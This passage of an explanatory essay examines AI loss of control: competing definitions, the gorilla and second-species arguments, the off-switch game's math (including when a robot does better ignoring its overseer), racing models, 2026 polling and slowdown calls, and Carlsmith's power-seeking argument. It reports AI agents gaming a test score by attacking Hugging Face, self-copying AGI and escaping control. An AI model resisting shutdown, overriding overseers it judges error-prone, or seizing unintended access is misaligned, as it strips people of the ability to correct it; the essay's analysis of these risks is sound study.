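The AGI that copied itself abroad clearly qualifies. The executive with a private AI does not, because someone still controls the system. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions, so the bank does not qualify either. The report describes slow regulation as a problem for policymakers. It could make loss of control more likely, but it is not an example of it.

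A narrow definition of loss of control helps people plan for emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts one to separate possible catastrophes from less serious failures. It also points out that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive without any say in what happens.

Other definitions include much smaller failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs up to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, and says loss of control would probably emerge gradually. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, separates mere "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting around one of its safeguards is technically a loss of control event. A policy practitioner interviewed for that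 study called the term "poorly defined to date".

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July by that standard, but not by the International AI Safety Report's, because it regained control without extreme cost. People who agree on the facts of the incident can therefore disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

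In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that discussion has focused too much on controlling AI and too little on what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so will still go hungry.

On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If a faulty AI system brought down the food supply, people could not get what they wanted, even though the system had no power over them. Control is also relative to a person or group, so the plotters in a coup gain control while everyone else loses it. The definition covers all four situations, but it also covers much else. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time.

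### Gorillas and the second species

One old reason to expect AGI to escape control is that the more intelligent party usually ends up in charge. The mathematician Alan Turing raised this possibility in a 1951 radio lecture. He said that if machines came to think more intelligently than we do, we should feel greatly humbled as a species, even if we could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

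In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion program, Turing (1951) went further and said we should expect machines to take control eventually. He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), an odd precedent because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes, Butler's machines never take control. The people of Erewhon fear that they will and destroy them first.

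Stuart Russell calls a modern version the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than we are, but their survival now depends mostly on us. The number of mountain gorillas has risen above 1,000 because people chose to protect them. The gorillas benefited, but they had no part in the decision, and people could reverse it.

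Gorillas have lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because they can no longer reliably get what they need. They never controlled humans, so they can't have lost control of us. The comparison is therefore better at illustrating what people might lose than how an AI system would escape.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the reasoning more fully in "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020). He calls it the "second species" argument:

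1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

The gorilla comparison mostly supports the last step, from greater intelligence to greater power. It offers little support for the third step, because gorillas had no influence over what humans would want. Evolution shaped humans to spread their own genes. AI developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward, test a system for dangerous behavior, and withhold it if it looks dangerous. Pointer reports that OpenAI canceled the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

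This is the best objection to the analogy. If developers could reliably give an AI the goals they intended, its greater intelligence would be good for us. But they can't yet do this, as shown by the agents that harmed Hugging Face in pursuit of a passing score. Dogs may be a closer comparison, since people bred them to be useful and friendly and mostly succeeded, but a dog can't outwit its breeder. We have no example of a species designing something more intelligent than itself, so we can't learn from either gorillas or dogs how well it would go.

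Humans also don't dominate gorillas by intelligence alone, because human power comes from millions of people sharing knowledge and working together. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, and a clever person can starve in a forest full of food. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha were no more intelligent than the explorers, but their ancestors had accumulated and passed on knowledge, including how to prepare the local plants.

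A single brilliant machine might therefore be much less powerful than the gorilla comparison suggests. But AI systems don't have to work alone. They learn from a large part of what humanity has written, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves through a message board in less than a week.

People could cooperate too, and they have more options than gorillas had. They can pass laws, use one AI system to monitor another, and cut off supplies. Early humans didn't need gorillas to provide their food, whereas the first AGI would need people to run power stations and make computer chips. That dependence might not last, but while it does, it gives people leverage that gorillas lacked. So although the analogy is a good reason to believe that a more intelligent species can take over, it is a poor guide to how likely AI is to do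 so.

### "We can just switch it off"

The most common reply to these fears is that someone can pull the plug if an AI misbehaves, an idea already present in Turing's phrase about turning off the power. The last section's example showed why an agent that cares only about finishing its task might stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a different kind of agent would leave the switch alone.

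Their game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling the person its plan and waiting for them to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the robot doesn't. The expected values are:

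- Act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to a person who never makes a mistake: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than its other options, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Deferring is strictly better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good. The robot treats the person's decision as information, so it accepts being switched off whenever the person chooses.

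Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*), or 6 − 6*e*. A bad action goes ahead with probability *e*, which contributes 0.4 × −10 × *e*, or −4*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10*e*. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, still far better than acting at once. At 40% the two options are worth the same, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the overseer.

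The 40% limit equals the probability that the action is bad because, with equal gains and losses, a robot that leans toward acting should defer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to an overseer who erred less than 5% of the time, and if it were certain, it would have no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

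Sometimes we want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not have an off switch within the toddler's reach. The danger is a machine that judges all people unfit to switch it off, whether or not it is right.

Developers could give an AI agent more reason to accept correction by making it less certain about what people want. But an agent that is too uncertain can't tell which actions are worth proposing, so it becomes less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. Companies that sell AI agents would have a reason to make them more confident, and more confident agents have less reason to accept correction.

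Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, whereas our example used a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have.

### What the game leaves out

The game is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent must resist being switched off. It doesn't show that AI companies are building agents that won't resist, because the robot in the game already has the goal of doing what is best for the person. Developers don't know how to train that goal reliably, and a robot with a different goal would have no reason to treat the person's decision as useful information.

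The person in the game also knows how good the action is, whereas real overseers may see only a summary written by the AI. If an agent proposes a 10,000-line change to a bank's software, its human supervisor may do little better than guess, and guessing is wrong half the time. In our example, the robot would then do better to act at once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adapts the game to players with incomplete information.

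In the game, the robot can learn only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act. The game also covers only one decision about one machine, whereas people would have to switch off many machines to stop an AGI that had already copied itself to other countries.

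The game also assumes that switching the system off does no harm. Suppose a hospital depends so heavily on an AI system that shutting it down has a value of −12. If the system proposes an action worth −10, a rational overseer will allow it, because the shutdown would be worse. The overseer leaves the switch alone even though it works and the system would let them use it. Gradually handing decisions to machines could therefore keep people from using an off switch, even if no machine resists. People can't simply turn off the internet either, although it has no goals.

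Even when people are willing to use an off switch, someone controls it. If that person is the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the switch doesn't make anyone else safer.

### What Americans mean by "human control"

In a survey of American adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". Adults under 30 were more likely to be concerned about the speed than those aged 60 and over (70% compared with 60%).

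The summer's break-ins don't seem to have caused a surge in worry. In February, 63% had already said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75%. The questions differ too much to conclude that worry has fallen, but there is no sign in the results that it has grown.

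About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to "ensure that AI stays under human control", in the Los Angeles Times' wording. This goal is easy to agree with, since hardly anyone would want AI out of human control.

The wording most naturally suggests a machine that people can't stop, because "stays" implies that humans are in control now and might not be later. But the question was about what the government should do, so people who think regulators are too slow also had good reason to agree. So did people worried about handing decisions to AI, who could take "human control" to mean that a person should make the final decision on a loan or a medical treatment.

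Control by a few companies or rulers fits the wording worst, because an AI that obeyed one billionaire would still be under human control. Yet some respondents who agreed may have been thinking of this. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want". Her complaint is about weak regulation and powerful companies, not about a machine with its own goals.

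Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, also said that he could not control what happened with AI. He seems to have meant his own influence, which he would lack even if engineers controlled every machine perfectly. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article by a pollster, finds similar concerns among workers and employers. Young Americans in focus groups worried that AI was shifting control from workers to companies. Among business owners and executives, 86% thought that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they used should be a priority.

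The article also reports that voters who had to choose leaned toward worrying about economic disruption over AI escaping human control. In the AP-NORC poll, where people didn't have to choose, about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Those may be the same request for someone who expects an employer to replace them with AI.

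## Racing between companies and between countries

Racing is one explanation for why sensible people would build an AGI that might escape control. Developers or countries race when they put less effort into safety because they fear that a rival will build AGI first. Even careful people can do this while wishing that everyone would slow down.

Competition becomes a dangerous race when safety work takes time, coming first brings a large reward, and nobody can make every competitor do that work. Two drugmakers may hurry to bring rival vaccines to market, but if a regulator makes both run the same trials, neither can get ahead by skipping them.

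A race to build AGI does no harm by itself if the AGI is safe, so someone who thinks AGI would be easy to control has little reason to fear the race, except perhaps for what the winner might do with it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies are trying to build the first AGI, and each can be careful or fast. The winner gets 10 points and the loser gets 2, but if the winner's AGI causes a disaster, both get 0. A careful winner avoids disaster 95% of the time, and a fast winner 70%. A fast company beats a careful one 90% of the time, and two companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win. These numbers are invented.

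If both companies are careful and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2, which averages 6. Each can therefore expect 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. If both are fast, each can expect 0.70 × 6 = 4.2. If only one is fast, the expected scores are:

- The fast company: (0.9 × 0.70 × 10) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 2) = 6.49
- The careful company: (0.9 × 0.70 × 2) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 10) = 2.21

The table shows what one company can expect from each choice.

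| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 5.7 | 2.21 |
| It is fast | 6.49 | 4.2 |

Going fast is better in both columns, so both companies go fast. Each then expects 4.2, although both would have preferred 5.7, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 30%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies already know the exact risks, so telling them that fast development is dangerous would change nothing, though convincing them that it is even more dangerous might. One optimistic company can start a race that its rival thinks is a mistake. If a company thought that a fast winner would avoid disaster only 60% of the time, it would stay careful against a careful rival. But if a more optimistic rival went fast, the worried company would go fast too, because its expected value would be 3.6 if it went fast and only 2.03 if it stayed careful.

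The scores also leave out people outside the two companies. They may not care which company wins, but they would still suffer in a disaster, so they could reasonably want far more caution than the companies do, even if everyone agreed about the odds.

Now suppose that losing isn't so bad, perhaps because the market has room for two products, and the loser gets 8. If both companies are careful, each expects 8.55. A company that went fast alone would drop to 7.06, so neither has a reason to start a race. But if both are already going fast, each expects 6.3, and a company that slowed down alone would expect only 5.99. Both situations are stable, so the companies could get stuck in the worse one.

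Assurance that a rival will be careful could stop the companies from racing. With these numbers, a company does better by being careful as long as it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will be careful too. In the original game, assurance doesn't help, because a company would go fast even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

In the original game, preventing or ending a race requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine. A company gains 0.79 by going fast against a careful rival, so a fine of 1 that was sure to be imposed would keep two careful companies careful. It would not end a race already under way, because a company that slowed down alone would lose 1.99. Ending the race would take a fine of at least 2, or at least 4 if the regulator caught only half of the offenders.

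### More rivals and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a more general model that allows any number of teams. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the model assigns it a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that won with a safety level of 0.4 would have a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

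Skill mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but when µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, so a team can go from last place to first by cutting precautions slightly.

The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which measures how much teams mind losing to one another. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-company game, enmity was 0.8 when the loser got 2 and 0.2 when the loser got 8.

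Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team with safety level *s* cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when:

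*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses 2 / (1 × 5) = 0.4. Under this formula, extra teams are dangerous because a team with many rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to bear the consequences of the risks it takes.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

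| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk grows with more teams and more enmity and, more surprisingly, with more information. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could win by choosing a little less than 0.5. The rival would do this because a nearly even chance of success is better than the nothing it gets from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by giving up safety altogether. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that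 didn't know how close its rival was could not make this calculation.

More information can sometimes make a race safer. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know everything have a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own capability. More teams can also make a race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

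In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies now test one another's products as soon as they come out, so they know much more about their rivals, though they still don't know how hard AGI will be to build. The model implies that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the model covers only knowledge of capability. In the version of the two-company game where the loser gets 8, both companies need to learn that their rival is taking proper precautions.

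Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favoring technical approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. They acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities, which often reduces risk in their model, could make trust harder to build.

Some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their tests. Competition encourages companies to do this work. To that extent, the danger is lower than in the model, where safety always reduces speed. But competition probably doesn't encourage work to prevent rare disasters that no customer has experienced yet.

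### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Few Americans mention a race when asked why they fear AI, but they do have opinions when asked about one directly. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September 2026, most people thought that the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and that it "must do so faster than China". The same respondents also tended to want AI development to slow down.

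A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important for the US to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Safe and responsible development was the choice of 73%, and 23% chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

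By then, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which may have raised support for one. But voters already preferred caution before that news. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

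People sound keener on US leadership in AI when asked about it on its own. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call it extremely or very important, and people aged 65 and over (56%) were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30 (26%).

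Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll made human control of AI a priority, but that the parties differed more on competing with other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times, slightly less than half of all adults considered competition with China highly important, far fewer than said the same about human control.

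Wanting AI to slow down and wanting to beat China look contradictory. Some respondents may not have compared the two views. Others may hold only one, since two majorities must overlap but don't have to overlap by much. The answers to Zhang and Dafoe's questions about military AI and cooperation with China suggest that many people hold both.

The two wishes can both come true, but only if both countries slow down. If an American company is ahead of a Chinese one and both drop to half speed, the American company is still ahead. A Chinese citizen, though, may have the same two wishes with the countries reversed. The two sides could agree on caution, but they couldn't both have the lead. The two companies in the original game face the same problem, since each would rather both were careful than both fast, but would also like to win. So a person with both wishes isn't necessarily confused.

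A better test would be to ask whether the US should slow down even if China doesn't. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll chose safety over staying ahead, but that doesn't commit them to falling behind. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, seemed willing to fall behind. She told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why Americans couldn't do better than "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". In the original game, the reasoning she objected to is correct for each side and leaves both worse off.

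### Opinion in seven countries

A race between countries also depends on what people elsewhere want. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices.

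People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. This is still a modest effect, equivalent to choosing the safety proposal about 56% of the time and the innovation proposal about 44%. The 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests a stronger preference partly because respondents there had nothing else to weigh.

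The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the US. It also appeared in China, but the difference was small enough that chance might explain it (*p* = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. They also found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others. If the people who make decisions about AI resemble that group, they may be more willing to race than the public.

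Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. People in China preferred national rules, and people in the US had no clear preference. These are the two countries whose agreement would matter most for ending a race. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and none offered a slowdown by both sides, so these answers don't mean that people in either country would reject a treaty to slow AGI. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the subject closest to a race between states.

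### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that a rival will go fast whatever you do. In the original game, a company that slows down against a fast rival gives up most of its own chance of winning but only reduces the chance of disaster from 30% to 27.5%, because the fast company will probably win anyway.

Who wins could matter too. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their surveillance and military power. If such a government would use AGI to dominate other countries, a score of 2 for losing is much too high, and a democracy might reasonably accept some extra risk of disaster to avoid it. But concentrated power is also a worry at home, since the winner might be a company or a leader that citizens can't hold to account.

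A lead can also let a developer take more precautions. When the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to total safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.5 can take every precaution. So a responsible developer might race now to build a lead that lets it be more careful later. But it would have to slow down when it was closest to winning, and its early speed might push rivals to go faster.

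Real companies sometimes stop when continuing would be the better move in the game, as OpenAI did when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were still releasing models. A company can face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation after a disaster far smaller than one that leaves everyone with nothing, so it may have more to lose by going fast than the game's invented numbers reflect. But a company that cancels a release can still keep building the next model.

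### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think calling AI development an arms race helps make it one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that this kind of talk could make cooperation harder and encourage people to cut corners, even if nobody was racing yet.

The strength of this criticism depends on the payoffs. In the version where the loser gets 8, a company races only if it is more than about 83% sure that its rival will. Speeches about a ruthless competitor could make both sides that sure, and both would then race as the speeches predicted. Leaders who hear that losing would be a catastrophe may also come to treat a payoff of 8 as if it were 2. But if losing really is that bad, both sides would race even without such talk.

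People can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The United States turned out to have more. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the US in developing AI, 12% thought the US was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who believe their country is behind may be more willing to accept risks to catch up.

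The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more concerned with what race talk does to the law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with supporters warning that America might otherwise lose the AI race to China, though the measure never became law. Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it rests on three assumptions:

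1. A country that gets ahead will stay ahead for long enough to benefit.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. A faster country is a safer one, even without safeguards.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He counters the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He rejects the third because a country's enemies would soon have the same unsafe technology, including tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and because a race to AGI could end with a system that nobody controls.

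His first point is the hardest to apply to AGI. A lead of a few months means little if rivals catch up at the usual rate, but it might become permanent if AI began to speed up its own development. That possibility makes racing more tempting and more dangerous, since the leader would have the least time for tests when it needed them most. The car example doesn't settle the second point either. Tesla sold its first cars years after regulators began tightening emissions rules, while supporters of racing worry about delays of months.

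Abiri's third point is the strongest, because it holds even if he is wrong about the other two. A country that wins a race to build a system it can't control hasn't gained any security. The remaining disagreement is about how likely the winner is to be unable to control its system, and many supporters of racing think this is unlikely.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies began publicly asking for a slowdown. The calls included a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes three steps in the essay: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Sam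 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment.

Outside evaluators could help when losing the race isn't too harmful, because they could assure a company that its rival was being careful. They would help less if each company still gained by going fast against a careful rival. In that case, companies need an agreement that punishes cheating, but competitors who make one privately risk breaking antitrust law. A government could impose the same rules on all of them, an idea most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported.

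President Trump refused to slow down, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he was concerned China would gain an advantage. The race between countries thus became an argument against slowing the race between companies. Late in September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covered internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon called for federal action, according to The Straits Times.

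Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that no federal AI law had passed by 30 October. She also describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, urging them to slow down as American companies had proposed. None had replied by 20 September, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview that day. Khanna said he wrote the letters to show the need for an agreement between the two governments. He wanted the agreement to ban AI that keeps improving itself and to require safeguards against biological and nuclear misuse, with checks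 at data centers to tell whether a computer was training a new model or running a finished one.

The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, objected that Chinese companies were copying American AI on an industrial scale, and that China was preparing to spend about $300 billion on data centers over five years. Khanna agreed about the copying but argued that it was a reason to regulate, since safeguards built into American models might be copied too. Copying also weakens the case for racing, because if Chinese companies rely partly on American models to keep up, an American slowdown would slow them too, though probably by less.

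Even with checks, an agreement would be difficult because no authority above the two governments could fine either one for cheating. Each would have to detect violations early enough to respond. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one training a harmless model. Khanna's proposal is easier to enforce if the most capable systems continue to need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

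Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither commits either country to slow down, but such a channel could give each side some evidence about whether the other is racing. Americans don't seem to expect much from it. Only 5% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a positive effect on relations between the US and China, the lowest figure among the seven areas in its survey.

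## How the fears form one argument, and where people reject it

A machine that acts for itself does little harm if people can correct it, and people are unlikely to lose control of a machine that never resists them. A machine that does resist is harmless if nobody releases it, but racing is one reason somebody might. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith combined these ideas into one argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each one was.

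### The six premises

Below are Carlsmith's premises in simpler words. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Nearest popular fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power | 65% | Acting for itself |
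| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Racing, in part |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Acting for itself |
| 4. Some of those in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Acting for itself, with racing as a cause |
| 5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Loss of control |
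| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but left the six estimates unchanged.

Carlsmith gave the premise about incentives 80% mainly because systems that plan would be useful, so even a company with no rivals would want them. Competition does more to support the next two premises. It makes a risky system more attractive to release, and once the least careful developers start using such systems, others feel pressure to do the same. If a treaty ended the race and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 65% to 30%, the total would fall from 5% to about 2.4%, with Carlsmith's other figures unchanged.

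The last premise is a judgment about value, which may be why it has no popular counterpart. Someone could reject it by arguing that AI systems would create a good future without us. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, especially if the systems are conscious, but he objects to AI forcing that outcome on people who never chose it.

Some of these figures are out of date. Companies now sell AI agents, so there is much less reason to doubt that people have an incentive to build systems that plan. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other four figures would give an overall probability of about 10%. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of AI systems seeking access that nobody meant them to have, though it caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

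*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument in plainer terms and adds the condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system would need to know this in order to scheme.

### The dispute over multiplying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People often hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can give a six-step argument at most 26%, but the same argument split into three steps up to 51%.

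Carlsmith discusses this problem. He rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide how much has to happen. For example, you might give a friend's planned restaurant a 20% chance of making her rich, then lower your estimate when someone asks separately about the loan, the location and the customers.

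It is also hard to estimate the probability of a later premise while assuming that the earlier ones are true. The 40% probability of permanent disempowerment applies to a world in which safe systems have proved hard to build, companies have used unsafe ones anyway, and the damage has already passed $1 trillion. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a number.

The conclusion could still be true if one of the premises is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% estimate leaves out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so it does not cover the total risk from AI.

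Some critics would set up the calculation differently. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mentions the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's view that it may be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail, any one of which would be enough. Three independent dangers of 5% each together give a risk of about 14%. The review itself objects that Carlsmith asks what a catastrophe would require rather than what safety would require. If safety requires the first developers to succeed, later developers to be just as careful, and nobody to steal a dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 51%.

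Carlsmith also tried a positive version of his argument, but it reverses the same six premises, so it doesn't answer this complaint. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of his work, one commenter objected that estimating the risk at 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident.

All this is good reason not to rely on the total. Using low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The list of premises is more useful than the total, because two people who disagree about the danger can use it to find out which premises they disagree on.

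### What the popular versions add and omit

Popular claims about AGI usually have a close relative in the research, but the two differ in what they assume.

| Popular claim | Nearest research claim | What the popular claim adds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
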